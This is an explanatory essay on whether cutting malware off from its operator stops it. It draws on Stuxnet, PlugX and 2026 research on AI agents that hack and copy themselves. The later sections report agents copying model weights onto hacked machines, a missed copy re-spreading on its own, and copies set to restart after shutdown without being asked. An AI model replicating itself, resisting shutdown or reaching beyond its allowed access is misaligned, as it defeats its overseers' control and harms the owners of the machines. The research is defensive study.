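# Why cutting a system off from its operator does not remove autonomous threat capability

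## What does the link between a system and its operator do?

Malware is software that someone runs on other people's computers without their permission, in order to steal, spy, extort money or break things. Much of it works by remote control. Once running, it contacts a server the attacker controls, collects orders, carries them out and reports back. The attacker is its *operator*, meaning any person or group that directs a system, including a developer running an AI model. The link that carries orders in and reports out is the *command-and-control channel*, or the channel. Finding and cutting that channel is a standard way to stop an intrusion.

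Autonomous threat capability is a system's ability to keep doing harm without contact with its operator. How much of it remains after the channel between them is cut depends on what the channel was used for. Cutting the channel works well against software that needs orders to do anything, but less well against software that can act without them. A *worm*, which copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help, may carry all its instructions from the day it is released, and an AI model may be able to make a plan while it is running.

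### The kill chain

An influential argument for cutting the channel came from the American defence company Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the term "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine and applied it to network intrusions, which they divided into seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruders choose and study their targets.
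2. Weaponization: they pack malicious code into something deliverable, often an ordinary-looking document.
3. Delivery: they get it to the target, usually by email, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, thanks to a software flaw or a user's mistake.
5. Installation: the code sets up a lasting foothold on the machine.
6. Command and control: the machine contacts the intruders' server, which gives them "hands on the keyboard" access.
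7. Actions on objectives: the intruders do what they came to do, typically steal data.

Intruders have to get through every stage, so a defender needs to stop them at only one. Hutchins and colleagues list tools for the sixth stage that detect, refuse, slow or redirect the traffic. Most of these are forms of *outbound monitoring*, which means watching or filtering traffic leaving a network in order to find or block a channel.

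The case study covers three malicious emails sent to Lockheed Martin in March 2009. The third exploited a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about, which should have favoured the attackers. But they had reused an internet address and a backdoor program from the earlier attempts, so the defenders recognised the email and blocked it on delivery. This is good evidence for breaking the chain early, but weak evidence for breaking it at stage six, because the attack was stopped before it got that far.

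The reasoning also depends on all seven stages being necessary. They were necessary for the intruders that Hutchins and colleagues had in mind, who were patient, well-funded spies whose malware "requires manual interaction". The paper presents these spies as the successors to self-propagating code, a danger that Hutchins and colleagues thought anti-virus software had greatly reduced, and it closes by placing the model in the context of espionage. If the malware doesn't need manual interaction, the attack no longer needs the sixth stage, command and control. A defender can still stop the attack by blocking delivery or fixing the flaw it exploits, but not by cutting the link to the operator.

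### What the channel carries

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Its entries on command and control describe traffic that carries commands to the remote machine and often carries the results back. The operator can therefore use the same link to send plans and receive status reports. Having both is more useful than having either alone, because an operator who learns that one approach has failed can order another.

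Operators can also use the channel to copy tools and other files into the victim's network and then pass them between machines inside, as MITRE's *Ingress Tool Transfer* describes. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026), a study of very small AI models inside malware, notes that malware which fetches new components this way exposes itself to detection on the network. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over C2 Channel* (2017) describes how stolen data commonly leaves in the same traffic as the operator's messages.

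The order to stop also travels over this link, so an operator who loses the link may be unable to stop the system. A worm called PlugX stayed on infected machines after its operators lost control of it. A China-linked group released the self-spreading version in 2020, and all known samples of one variant connected to a single internet address. Researchers at the French security company Sekoia took over that address in September 2023. Aimé and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that hundreds of thousands of addresses contacted the researchers' server in the first weeks. After six months, the total had passed 2.5 million, and 90,000 to 100,000 addresses were still connecting every day, according to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*. These counts are only a rough guide to the number of infected machines, because one machine may use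 several addresses over time and many machines may share one.

A command sent through the channel ended many of the infections. Whoever controlled the server could send commands to the malware, and Sekoia had found one that made it delete itself. The FBI tested this command and, under nine court warrants, used it to remove the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States by January 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

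### Four designs and what they need

Early malware needed an attacker to control it, and later families automated their spread, execution and communications. The brief history in *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) counts the botnet as an important step. In a botnet, one operator directs a large set of infected machines through central or distributed servers. The machines in a plain botnet wait for orders, so they depend on their link to the operator for nearly everything.

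Pre-programmed malware, at the other end, follows a plan that its developer settles before release. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017, as each having a fixed set of flaws to exploit. Following a fixed plan makes such malware independent of its operator but also rigid. A target that differs from what the developer expected may defeat the attack, and patching the flaws on the list stops the spread.

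AI can make a system less rigid while keeping it independent. An *agent* is an AI model set up to pursue a goal by taking actions, seeing the results and choosing the next action. The model only produces text or similar output. Ordinary software around it, called the *agent scaffold*, gives it memory, tools and a loop in which to act. Whether an agent needs a link depends on where the model runs.

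The model that plans a system's actions may run on the servers of a provider such as Google. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, works this way. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the program sends a description of what is on the phone's screen to Google's Gemini model and gets back the next tap or swipe. Malware of this kind has one link to its operator and another to the provider. The provider does not direct the operation, but its model plans each step. PROMPTSPY's operators can use their link to replace the keys that give access to Gemini, so losing one key need not end the operation. Google has since disabled the assets connected with PROMPTSPY.

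Dependence on a provider limits an attacker because ordinary network defences can block the traffic, according to *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Jack Hutchins and colleagues, 2025). *Living off the Local Model* (2026) adds that the provider can revoke the credentials. The credentials are also often exposed. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* reports that a year-long search of VirusTotal, a large collection of suspicious files, found over 7,000 samples containing more than 6,000 different access keys, though not all of those files are necessarily malicious.

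The alternative is a *local model*, one that runs on a machine the agent already has access to. This requires the model's *weights*, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who has this file can run the model, and anyone can download the file for an *open-weight model* and use it without the developer's involvement. Guan and colleagues built an experimental worm that works this way. It runs an open-weight model on infected machines that have a suitable graphics processor, and these also do the reasoning for infected machines that lack one. No provider can switch the worm off, and there is "no single point of control whose removal halts propagation".

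What each design needs from outside the network it has entered:

| Function | Remote-controlled botnet | Pre-programmed malware | Agent calling a provider's model | Agent with a local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next step | Channel | Nothing | Link to the provider | Nothing |
| New tools | Channel | Does without them | Channel, or the provider's model writes them | Nothing, if the model can write them |
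| Spread and sabotage | Channel, for the order | Nothing | Link to the provider | Nothing |
| Getting stolen data out | Channel or another way out | Channel or another way out | Channel or another way out | Channel or another way out |
| Reports to the operator | Channel | Channel, if it has one | Channel | Channel, if it has one |
| New targets of the operator's choosing | Channel | Channel, if it has one | Channel | Channel, if it has one |
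| Order to stop | Channel | Channel, if it has one | Channel, or the provider withdraws access | Channel, if it has one |

Real malware mixes these designs. PlugX received commands like a botnet and spread by itself like a worm, so it could keep spreading after its operators no longer controlled it and still carry out a command to delete itself.

### Cutting one server, all outbound traffic, or every connection

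People say that a defender has "cut off" a piece of malware when they mean rather different things.

The mildest measure is to block or seize one server. This was decisive with PlugX, whose only channel was one address, but it is often less effective. MITRE's catalogue lists fallback channels, which operators use when the main one fails, and PROMPTSPY is also designed to allow a change of server. Blocking one server may therefore delay the operator by only a few hours.

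Blocking all outbound traffic goes much further, because it cuts off both the operator and any AI provider. An agent that relies on a provider's model then loses its planner as well as its orders. But the machines inside the network can still communicate with one another. MITRE lists traffic among infected hosts as a normal part of command and control, and in Guan and colleagues' worm the reasoning itself travels over such internal connections. An *air gap*, the absence of any network connection to the outside, is the most complete form of this measure, but people still carry USB sticks and other removable media across it. MITRE describes operators who relay commands this way, though it works only if they have compromised a machine on each side.

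The remaining measure is to isolate the machines from each other as well. *Segmentation* divides a network so that a compromised machine can reach few others; at the extreme, a defender disconnects the infected machine. The worm's independence from its operator does not help it spread past these barriers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which discusses the same AI worm, accepts that such a worm might keep operating after its original attacker is gone, but notes that segmentation, host isolation, patching and revoking stolen credentials still break the paths along which it spreads. Isolation does not undo the damage on machines the worm has already compromised.

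All these measures are forms of *containment*, which means limiting what a system can reach or affect. *Boxing*, an idea from the literature on advanced AI, is a strict form in which an AI system can affect the world only through a few controlled outputs.

### The argument

The case that cutting the channel is not enough can now go into premises:

1. Cutting the channel removes only those functions that depend on the channel.
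2. A designer can put the planning inside the system, either as fixed instructions or as a model that plans.
3. Sabotage and spread within the system's reach need no reply from outside.
4. So cutting the channel does not, in general, remove the capability for sabotage and spread.

Many attacks still depend on a link to the outside. Stealing data requires a way to send it out, whether the operator or the software plans the theft. Extortion usually requires contact, because software can encrypt a hospital's files unaided but somebody has to receive the payment and hand over the key. The operator also needs contact to change targets, unless he foresaw the change and wrote it into the plan. Hutchins and colleagues took theft to be the typical objective of the intruders they studied, so cutting every way out would defeat most of those intruders even if their software kept running for years.

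Premise 1 is close to a truism, but it is useful because it makes us ask what each function depends on. Premise 3 is almost as hard to dispute, because files are deleted or encrypted on the machine that holds them, and copying a program to a neighbouring machine takes only a connection to that machine. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. PlugX is weaker evidence than it looks. Machines that call in every day prove that infections last, but the daily counts do not separate old infections from new ones.

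Most of the disagreement is over premise 2. A system can certainly carry its own plan, as Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, did across an air gap. But plans vary in how well they work once the surroundings stop matching what the author expected. At that point, operators used to supply judgement over the link. The more of that judgement a local model can supply, the less a defender gains by cutting the operator off. If the model is poor, the system may keep running after the cut but make no progress. Tests are needed to determine which of these outcomes a defender will face.

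The link's role also depends on who the operator is. A *threat model* is an account of who or what might cause harm, by what means, and which defences are expected to stop it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) separates two threat models for AI agents: people who deliberately release an AI worm, and an agent that copies itself on its own initiative. Defenders want to cut the link between a deliberately released worm and its operator. When an agent acts on its own, the operator is the developer, who would like to keep the link. The agent has no outside party sending it orders or collecting money, so the need for contact, which limits extortion and retargeting, gives less protection here. The agent still needs a way to send data out, because copying itself to a machine elsewhere requires moving its weights there.

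## What did Stuxnet do beyond its operators' reach?

Stuxnet is a worm built to sabotage Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, discovered it in June 2010, at least a year after it began spreading. Most of the public analysis comes from researchers at Symantec, an American security company, who took the code apart, and Ralph Langner, a German specialist in the security of industrial equipment, who worked out what the code was meant to do to the plant. Reporters have attributed the worm to the United States and Israel.

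An enrichment plant spins uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Controllers, which are small industrial computers without a screen or keyboard, run the valves and motors. Engineers program the controllers from Windows computers, which they often keep off the internet and sometimes off any network. In *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, Symantec's main report, Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) concluded that the computer Stuxnet most needed to reach probably had no outbound access. Stuxnet's operators could not count on sending it orders, so they put everything the sabotage required into the worm.

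Falliere and colleagues call their account of the attack speculation because they inferred it from the worm's features and had not seen the plant's network. The inference is still reasonable, because the designers took great pains to move Stuxnet between networks on USB sticks and in shared files, and most of that effort would have been wasted on a target that was online.

The worm also had to recognise its target without help. The earliest known version, Stuxnet 0.5, looked for equipment labels in the pattern that Natanz used and for the plant's arrangement of 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. On any other machine it could keep spreading, but it did not start the sabotage. According to OTbase's *The Stuxnet Story*, a history from Langner's company, this is why the worm reached so many other places without damaging their control systems. In most intrusions an operator decides whether a compromised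 machine is worth attacking, but Stuxnet's designers made that decision before they released it.

### What the command servers were for

In the versions of Stuxnet that spread from 2009 onwards, an infected machine with internet access contacted the operators through one of two servers, in Malaysia and Denmark. It reported its name, its network address and whether it had the Siemens software that engineers use to program the controllers. The server could send back a program for the machine to run. This would have let the operators deliver new tools or a new version of the worm, but Falliere and colleagues had not detected them doing so.

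Infected machines without internet access could still get a new version of Stuxnet from other infected machines on their local network. The copies compared version numbers, and the newer one replaced the older. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5 command and control capabilities* explains that one updated copy brought into an isolated plant, for example on a USB stick, could update every infected machine on that network.

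Symantec's researchers gave two reasons for this feature. In September 2010 Liam O Murchu thought that Stuxnet's creators had expected to lose their servers and wanted another way to update it, according to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Updates Through P2P Communications* (2010). Two months later Symantec published a version of the dossier that said the operators wanted to reach machines that had no internet access but shared a local network with machines that did. Symantec judged the feature an unlikely substitute for the servers, since it hardly works beyond a local network. The second explanation fits the target better, though the two overlap. Operators who had lost their servers could still have updated the worm, but only by getting a new copy onto the target's local network.

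Symantec's 2013 paper *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, identified four command servers that this version contacted, in the United States, Canada, France and Thailand. The servers posed as the website of an advertising agency. An infected machine first reported that the infection had succeeded and then asked for an update. OTbase, Langner's company, writes in its history that Stuxnet 0.5 contacted no command servers and worked "autonomously and in perfect silence", but Symantec's account comes directly from the code, so OTbase is wrong on this point.

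Stuxnet 0.5, an early version of the worm, depended little on its servers. Its operators could send it new code but could not give it detailed commands. McDonald and colleagues say this was because a worm meant for isolated networks had to be autonomous. The operators also programmed it to stop contacting its servers after 11 January 2009 but to keep spreading for nearly six more months.

### How far it spread

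Symantec began monitoring traffic to the two later servers on 20 July 2010. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers. They connected from more than 40,000 internet addresses in over 155 countries, and about 60% of the computers were in Iran.

These figures count only infected computers that could reach the servers, so they leave out those behind air gaps, which mattered most to the operators. The total is best read as a minimum for all Stuxnet infections, and it does not show how many machines at Natanz were infected.

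Each copy of Stuxnet carried a log of the computers it had passed through. Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet dossier available* reports that the company collected 3,280 copies, including samples from six other firms. The logs covered about 12,000 infections, all of which led back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The operators released the worm into these organisations in several waves between June 2009 and May 2010, targeting one of them three times. In the fastest case, the first infection came twelve hours after the developers finished that version, if the clocks on the machines were right.

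O Murchu concluded from the logs that every Stuxnet infection had started outside the Natanz plant (Virus Bulletin, *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets rather than escape from*, 2014). This contradicts an early story that the worm had escaped from Natanz by accident. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) also rejects that story, because an infected controller held only the sabotage code, not the part that spreads, and so could not have infected the engineer's laptop that supposedly carried the worm out. Langner thinks contractors took Stuxnet into Natanz on their own computers and USB sticks, and also to their other clients, some of whom had remote connections to networks on other continents.

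If that is right, the operators could get a new version into the plant without using the command servers, by infecting a contractor and waiting. Blocking every command server would have left this route open. The route was slow and uncertain, and the operators got nothing back unless an infected machine later went online.

### What happened when Iran blocked the servers

On 22 August 2010 Symantec noticed that Iran, until then the centre of the outbreak, had stopped reporting new infections. Anyone who saw only the graph of infections might have thought that Iran had removed the worm, or at least stopped its spread.

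Falliere and colleagues thought it more likely that Iran had blocked connections to the command servers than that infections had stopped. Their graph showed how many new internet addresses contacted the servers each day, and that number would fall to zero in either case. Microsoft had patched one of the flaws Stuxnet used on 2 August, so some decline was to be expected. But owners install patches at different times, and worms like this usually keep finding machines that nobody has updated, so patching is unlikely to have ended new infections across a whole country in under three weeks. Langner treats the block as a fact and attributes it to Iran's national telecommunications provider.

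Langner also writes that the operators lost all online control at this point, but they had probably lost it a month earlier. According to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet network information*, the company redirected traffic away from the operators' servers in July so that the operators could no longer control the infected machines or collect information from them. Within 72 hours, it saw nearly 14,000 internet addresses trying to make contact. The August block instead cut off the people who were counting infections.

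The block may still have made sense to Iran. Infected machines were sending their names and addresses abroad, along with whether they ran the Siemens software, and Symantec, an American company, was now receiving this data. But infected computers kept their copies of the worm, which could still spread over local networks and USB sticks, and the sabotage code needed nothing from outside. Symantec had been using the data to help warn infected organisations, and the block stopped it from doing so for new infections in Iran.

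In Langner's words, Stuxnet was now "all on its own, executing autonomously", as its designers had intended. OTbase reports that Iran halted all operations at Natanz in November 2010 to get rid of the worm. If so, the plant was still dealing with Stuxnet three months after the block and four months after the operators lost their servers.

In July, Symantec expected cutting off Stuxnet's servers to achieve more than it did, because its researchers believed the worm was meant to steal documents about critical infrastructure. If they had been right, redirecting the traffic would have defeated most of the operation. It did much less because Stuxnet was built for sabotage. Defenders often have to decide whether to cut a channel before they know what the malware is designed to do.

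### How much damage it did

Nobody outside the operation and the plant knows how much damage Stuxnet caused. Langner, who has no doubt about what it was built to do, writes that the outcome at Natanz is unclear, partly because no one has published how many controllers it infected. Some other fault could in theory explain the problems that international inspectors recorded in 2009. Two years earlier, Langner (2011) had also written that the code shows what Stuxnet was intended to do, but not what it did.

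The International Atomic Energy Agency's quarterly inspection reports offer suggestive evidence. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS, 2010), an American research group that follows nuclear programmes, reviewed them and found that by February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one part of the plant. According to OTbase, Iran shut down over 600 centrifuges in August 2009, more than 300 in November and another 164 two months later. ISIS calculated that 1,000 centrifuges would be over a tenth of the largest number ever installed there.

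Iran's centrifuges were already unreliable. A protection system kept the plant running when individual machines failed, and in the summer of 2010 the plant had about 5,000 spares for some 4,000 centrifuges in operation. Engineers may also have disconnected working centrifuges to look for the cause of the trouble. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the nuclear programme back by two years, and he argues that its operators wanted to wear the centrifuges out gradually because Iran could have replaced a large number of destroyed ones from stock. Gradual wear would explain why the damage is hard to see, but so would a small amount of damage.

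All of these shutdowns came before July 2010, while the operators still had their servers, so they are not evidence that Stuxnet did physical harm after losing its link to them. The case for its independence is that, if it damaged centrifuges at all, it probably did so from computers that had never been able to contact a server.

### What took the place of the channel

An operator who cannot give instructions during an attack has to work them out in advance. Stuxnet's operators needed the plant's design before they could write the sabotage code, because controllers are set up differently at each such plant. Falliere and colleagues suggest that an insider or an earlier piece of malware stole the design documents. The developers would then have needed a copy of the equipment to test their code. Falliere and colleagues estimate that the full cycle may have taken five to ten core developers six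 months, not counting managers and quality assurance staff.

That is a modest team, but the estimate covers only part of the effort. Langner argues that the developers must have tested Stuxnet on working centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, since empty ones would have behaved differently. Only a state could have built such a test plant in secret. He was also struck by how much detailed intelligence about the target plant the code reflected.

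The two published accounts of where the knowledge came from both rely on unnamed officials. In an interview published by Michigan Public (2012), *New York Times* reporter David Sanger described a small program called a beacon, which the Americans and Israelis sent into Natanz before the attack. He said it mapped the plant's electronics and then "phoned home" to the two countries' intelligence agencies. *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reports that an Iranian engineer working for Dutch intelligence got into the plant by posing as a mechanic and supplied crucial data. The two accounts are compatible, and the operators may well have used both sources.

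If Sanger is right, Stuxnet did depend on a link out of Natanz, but only before the worm arrived. Outbound monitoring might have caught the beacon that sent the information out. By the time Iran blocked the command servers, that information had been abroad for years and was already part of the code.

Relying on prior knowledge also made the attack brittle. Langner writes that any change to the plant's configuration could have made the early version ineffective, or crashed a program and exposed the attack. This version, Stuxnet 0.5, could recognise three ways of numbering the centrifuges, and it checked the setup again whenever engineers loaded new software onto a controller. But if the check failed, it could only withhold the attack. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in each group, which would have made the early attack useless.

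Stuxnet relied on people to adapt it. Someone uploaded a copy of Stuxnet 0.5 to a public scanning service in November 2007, and the next version that researchers have recovered dates from June 2009. The later version used a different method of sabotage and spread much more aggressively. McDonald and colleagues take the change as a sign that the early version had not fully met its operators' goals. Langner offers several other explanations, including that the operators could no longer get the worm onto the right computers by hand. Whatever the reason, a new plan required developers to write and test new code and get it into the plant again, whereas an AI agent might be able to revise its plan on the spot.

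The new version's aggressive spread also made it easier to discover. With no operator to guide it to the right computer, Stuxnet had to copy itself widely enough to come across one. Falliere and colleagues think this may have been necessary, and that the operators may have accepted infections elsewhere as a side effect. Antivirus companies had missed the worm's quieter predecessor, but those infections gave them many more chances to find the new version.

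Langner warned in 2013 that other attackers could manage with much less preparation. Natanz was unusual and secret, but power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment from a few manufacturers, so an engineer who knows one plant knows a good deal about the next. He also estimated that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost had gone into hiding the attack, and a less cautious attacker could save that money. But in OTbase's history, looking back after ten years, he counted only one confirmed and successful attack of this kind worth mentioning, on part of Ukraine's power grid in 2015, and admitted that he had expected many more. The necessary knowledge may be harder to get than he thought, or few of the people who could get it may have wanted to use it.

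### Whether the air gap failed

Many companies and governments responded to Stuxnet by recommending air gaps, antivirus software and security patches. Langner thought all three were the wrong lesson, and that people who emphasised them had not understood how the attack worked.

His simplest argument is against antivirus software, which looks for malware that somebody has already identified and so will miss a worm written for one plant. Antivirus companies took about six years to recognise the 2007 upload, even though it was in a collection they use. Microsoft quickly patched the flaws in Windows, but much of what Stuxnet did to the controllers relied on features that worked as the manufacturer had intended, and some of these still had no patch in 2013.

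Langner calls separating networks "a good thing per se" but is scathing about treating it as sufficient, since Stuxnet had shown how to cross an air gap by infecting the computers of people who are allowed in. A contractor who plugs a laptop into a control cabinet bypasses the firewall. Langner wanted plant owners to spend years changing how they build and run their systems, so that an attacker who got in could do less.

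This argument seems right about what an air gap can guarantee, but it understates how much harder the one at Natanz probably made the attack. Because the operators could not direct the attack from a distance, they had to learn the plant's layout beforehand, build somewhere to test the code, find contractors to carry it in and accept that a change in the plant could ruin the plan. Two governments apparently had the resources to do all this for a target they cared about a great deal. Most attackers would not, so an air gap may still be enough to stop them, even if a determined state can cross it.

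## What have AI agents done in tests without an operator or a provider's model?

Two studies from May and June 2026 tested whether AI agents can work out their own plan inside a victim's network, which Stuxnet could not do. Both found that they can, at least against weakly protected machines. However, the agents in both studies had some help from outside the network they had entered.

### The separate skills

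Earlier tests measured the necessary skills separately. *RepliBench*, published in 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, covers the skills an agent would need to spread copies of itself across the internet. The agent would have to get hold of a model's weights, find money or computing power, set up a copy on a new machine and keep that copy out of human control. The institute tested seven models on 20 groups of tasks. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the groups, and on the hardest versions of nine.

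The institute did not test the steps in sequence. It argued that a model that fails some of the tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that passes them all might still be unable to. In 2025 no model could pass the identity checks that financial firms run on new customers. Models also struggled to copy weights out past realistic defences and to set up lasting copies from scratch.

Two of these obstacles matter less to a worm. An agent has to pass an identity check only if it pays for its computers, and the agents in both 2026 studies broke into machines instead. An agent built on an open-weight model also doesn't need to steal the weights, because it already has them. It still has to get a working copy running on an unfamiliar machine.

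### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow, tested whether a freely available AI model could drive a computer worm. Many experts had assumed such models were too weak, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The researchers took an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre graphics processor and put it in their own agent scaffold without further training. They have withheld the model's name and much of the scaffold.

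The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices, such as a printer and a camera. Each machine had at least one planted weakness, such as a well-known software flaw or a setup mistake like a reused password. In each of 15 runs, the worm started on one machine, with no information about what else was on the network or how to get into it, and ran for seven days without human help.

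On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The copies made further copies, reaching five generations in a typical run and seven at most. Because a copy could alter its own code, the researchers checked the worm's logs against direct inspection of the machines and reported only what both supported.

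The worm took control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70%. Guan and colleagues give the share as 73.8%, which Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm…*, repeated as nearly three-quarters of the machines. The higher figure seems to come from dividing by the 31.3 weaknesses the worm identified instead of the 33 machines. The difference is small, and 70% is still high for a model that many people had dismissed.

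The worm was versatile but unreliable. It may be able to target any known flaw, as the Star reports, but it can't exploit them all consistently. On a machine with the flaw that WannaCry used in 2017, it took control in 8 of 30 attempts. WannaCry carried a ready-made attack, while the Toronto worm had to work one out on the spot. On another machine, which had the flaw used to steal data from the credit agency Equifax in 2017, it succeeded once in 54 attempts.

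The researchers also did some of the work before release, as happened with Stuxnet. The model made so many mistakes in setting up copies of itself that they wrote software to handle the routine parts, leaving the model to deal with whatever went wrong. With this help, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over, a higher rate than the model would have achieved alone.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%, well above its average. For two of them, the researchers had supplied a document with public instructions for using the flaw, which makes the result less surprising. The result is good evidence that a small model can apply new information without retraining, but not that the model could have discovered the flaws.

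### Why repeated attempts mattered

In *Import AI 467*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark estimated that a single attempt by the worm succeeds from start to finish about 37% of the time. The worm found the weakness about 80% of the time, took control in about 53% of those cases and then copied itself in 88% of the cases where it had control. It still ended up on 62% of the machines.

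The main reason is that the worm tried again. If each attempt had a 37% chance of success regardless of earlier attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 60% with two attempts and 75% with three. The worm made about two attempts per machine in each run. Different copies often attacked a difficult machine in turn, and a new copy could find an approach that the last one had missed.

This calculation is only a rough guide because the machines varied so much. The worm compromised one machine in all 15 attempts, while two others together withstood 101 of 103. The worm also kept returning to machines that had resisted it, but had no reason to attack a machine again once it was running there. Failures therefore accumulated on the hard machines, which lowered the success rate per attempt without reducing the number of machines the worm held at the end.

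Clark partly avoids this problem because his 53% comes from averages that weight each machine equally. Guan and colleagues list 996 attempts to take control in total. About a third of them (337) succeeded, before counting any failures in copying. Both figures are correct, but the share of the network finally reached is a better measure of how much of it is at risk.

The worm made hundreds of queries to the model for each target and took about five days to reach half the network, which Guan and colleagues acknowledge is slower than traditional worms. In a real attack, though, hijacked machines would do the computing, so extra attempts would cost the attacker nothing. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, said in an interview published by eNCA, *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), that a human attacker would not have spent time on a rarely used laptop in somebody's basement,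 but a worm can use it to launch attacks on more interesting targets.

### No operator, but still a network

Papernot also stressed in the interview that the agent "is launched by a human". The worm needed no further orders after launch.

In one run, which the researchers left out of their main results, they had mistakenly packed the test network's management passwords in with the worm's code. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread quickly. After 80 hours the researchers shut the copies down by hand, but they missed one, which still had the passwords. The worm then spread through the network a second time without anyone telling it to resume. In two other runs, the worm arranged for a copy to restart if someone shut it down, although nobody had asked it to.

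The Toronto worm worked without an operator, but it relied heavily on its network. Most of the 33 machines could not run the model. Copies on these weak machines are designed to depend on stronger infected machines for their reasoning, so a defender who disconnected them from the stronger machines would leave them unable to plan.

In the 15 main runs, no infected machine ran the model. Guan and colleagues had 30 graphics processors for 15 simultaneous runs, so they put the processors in a shared pool outside the simulated company network. Each copy of the worm sent its queries to the copy that had created it, which relayed them back through the chain to the first machine. That machine queried the pool, and the answers returned by the same route.

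The researchers intended the pool to represent powerful machines that the worm had already infected elsewhere. On that reading, the worm entered the company dependent on an outside connection for all its planning. Although the connection did not lead to an operator or a commercial provider, blocking it at the start would have stopped the worm from planning. The block would have come too late only once the worm was running the model on a machine inside the company.

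The team separately tested whether the worm could set up its model on a new machine, using the five machines meant to have graphics processors. The worm had administrator's rights from the start, so the test did not cover breaking in. In 22 of 32 attempts (69%), the worm got the model running on the new machine and launched a copy that used it. Ordinary copying, in which the new copy has no model of its own, worked in 30 of the 32.

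Guan and colleagues argue that the shared pool did not exaggerate how far the worm spread, because a copy that fails to set up its own model can use one that is already running. They accept that the pool may have exaggerated how fast the worm spread. Their argument holds as long as the copy can reach a running model. If a defender had blocked all outbound traffic, the worm would first have had to set up at least one model inside the network. It had five suitable machines to try, so it would probably have succeeded in many runs, but no published run combines the two tests.

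The worm's copies also needed software that it tried to download from the internet. To keep the worm contained, the researchers had the isolated network answer these requests from a store of saved files, so the downloads appeared to work normally. They do not report how well the worm would have spread without the store. On an air-gapped network, it would have had to find the software on the machines there or carry it in.

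The researchers also put information about the latest flaws inside the test, where the worm could find it. Goldman writes that the worm could read public advisories "online in real time", but it had no internet connection. A worm in the wild would have to fetch such advisories or get them from someone. Cutting it off would help defenders by keeping it from learning about flaws made public later, but would not protect machines with older weaknesses, which made up 30 of the 33 machines in the test.

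### Copying a model to a hacked machine

A month before the Toronto study, Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which tested a narrower task. The researchers told an agent to break into a particular machine, copy a model and its scaffold there, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copied model answered a request.

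The best-known result is the rapid improvement of Claude Opus models. The success rate rose from 6% of runs for Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 16% for Opus 4.5 in November and 81% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Each figure is based on 36 or 37 runs and excludes those in which the model refused the task. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33% between August 2025 and March 2026.

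These agents had no operator during the run, but they depended on a provider. Claude ran on remote servers, and the weights it copied belonged to a different model, the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The 81% measures how often a strong remote model can install a weaker one on somebody else's machine. Anthropic could have ended such an operation by withdrawing access before the copy was running, but not afterwards. The copy would be less capable than Claude, though. When Palisade had this Qwen model do the whole job itself, it succeeded in 19% of runs.

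Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open-weight model that needs only one graphics processor, had the best result without a provider. It copied itself in 16 of 48 runs, or 33%. These rates exclude refusals, which were common for some models. The larger Qwen refused in 77 of 124 runs. Refusals are weak protection, because people who hold a model's weights can train it not to refuse.

Palisade also tested whether the copies could spread further. After one instruction on a machine in Canada, Qwen3.6-27B spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, breaking into each through a different kind of flaw. The researchers then stopped it. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. In a separate series with the larger Qwen, copies succeeded in 9% of runs at the second machine and 6% at the third, again without refusals, so most chains would have been short.

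A chain across three continents needs the internet. Each step moved a very large file, about 119 gigabytes for the larger Qwen, and in some runs the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the machine it was on. Once the copy was running, it needed nothing from outside to plan.

The tests differ in what they removed and what they left in place:

| Test | Orders after launch | Where the planning model ran | Other help from outside the infected machine |
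|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto worm, 15 main runs | None | Shared processors outside the test network | Saved software downloads; a document on new flaws |
| Toronto worm, separate setup test | None | On the new machine in 22 of 32 attempts | Administrator's rights from the start; shared processors to fall back on |
| Palisade, Claude and GPT models | None | A provider's servers | The weights to be copied; the target's address |
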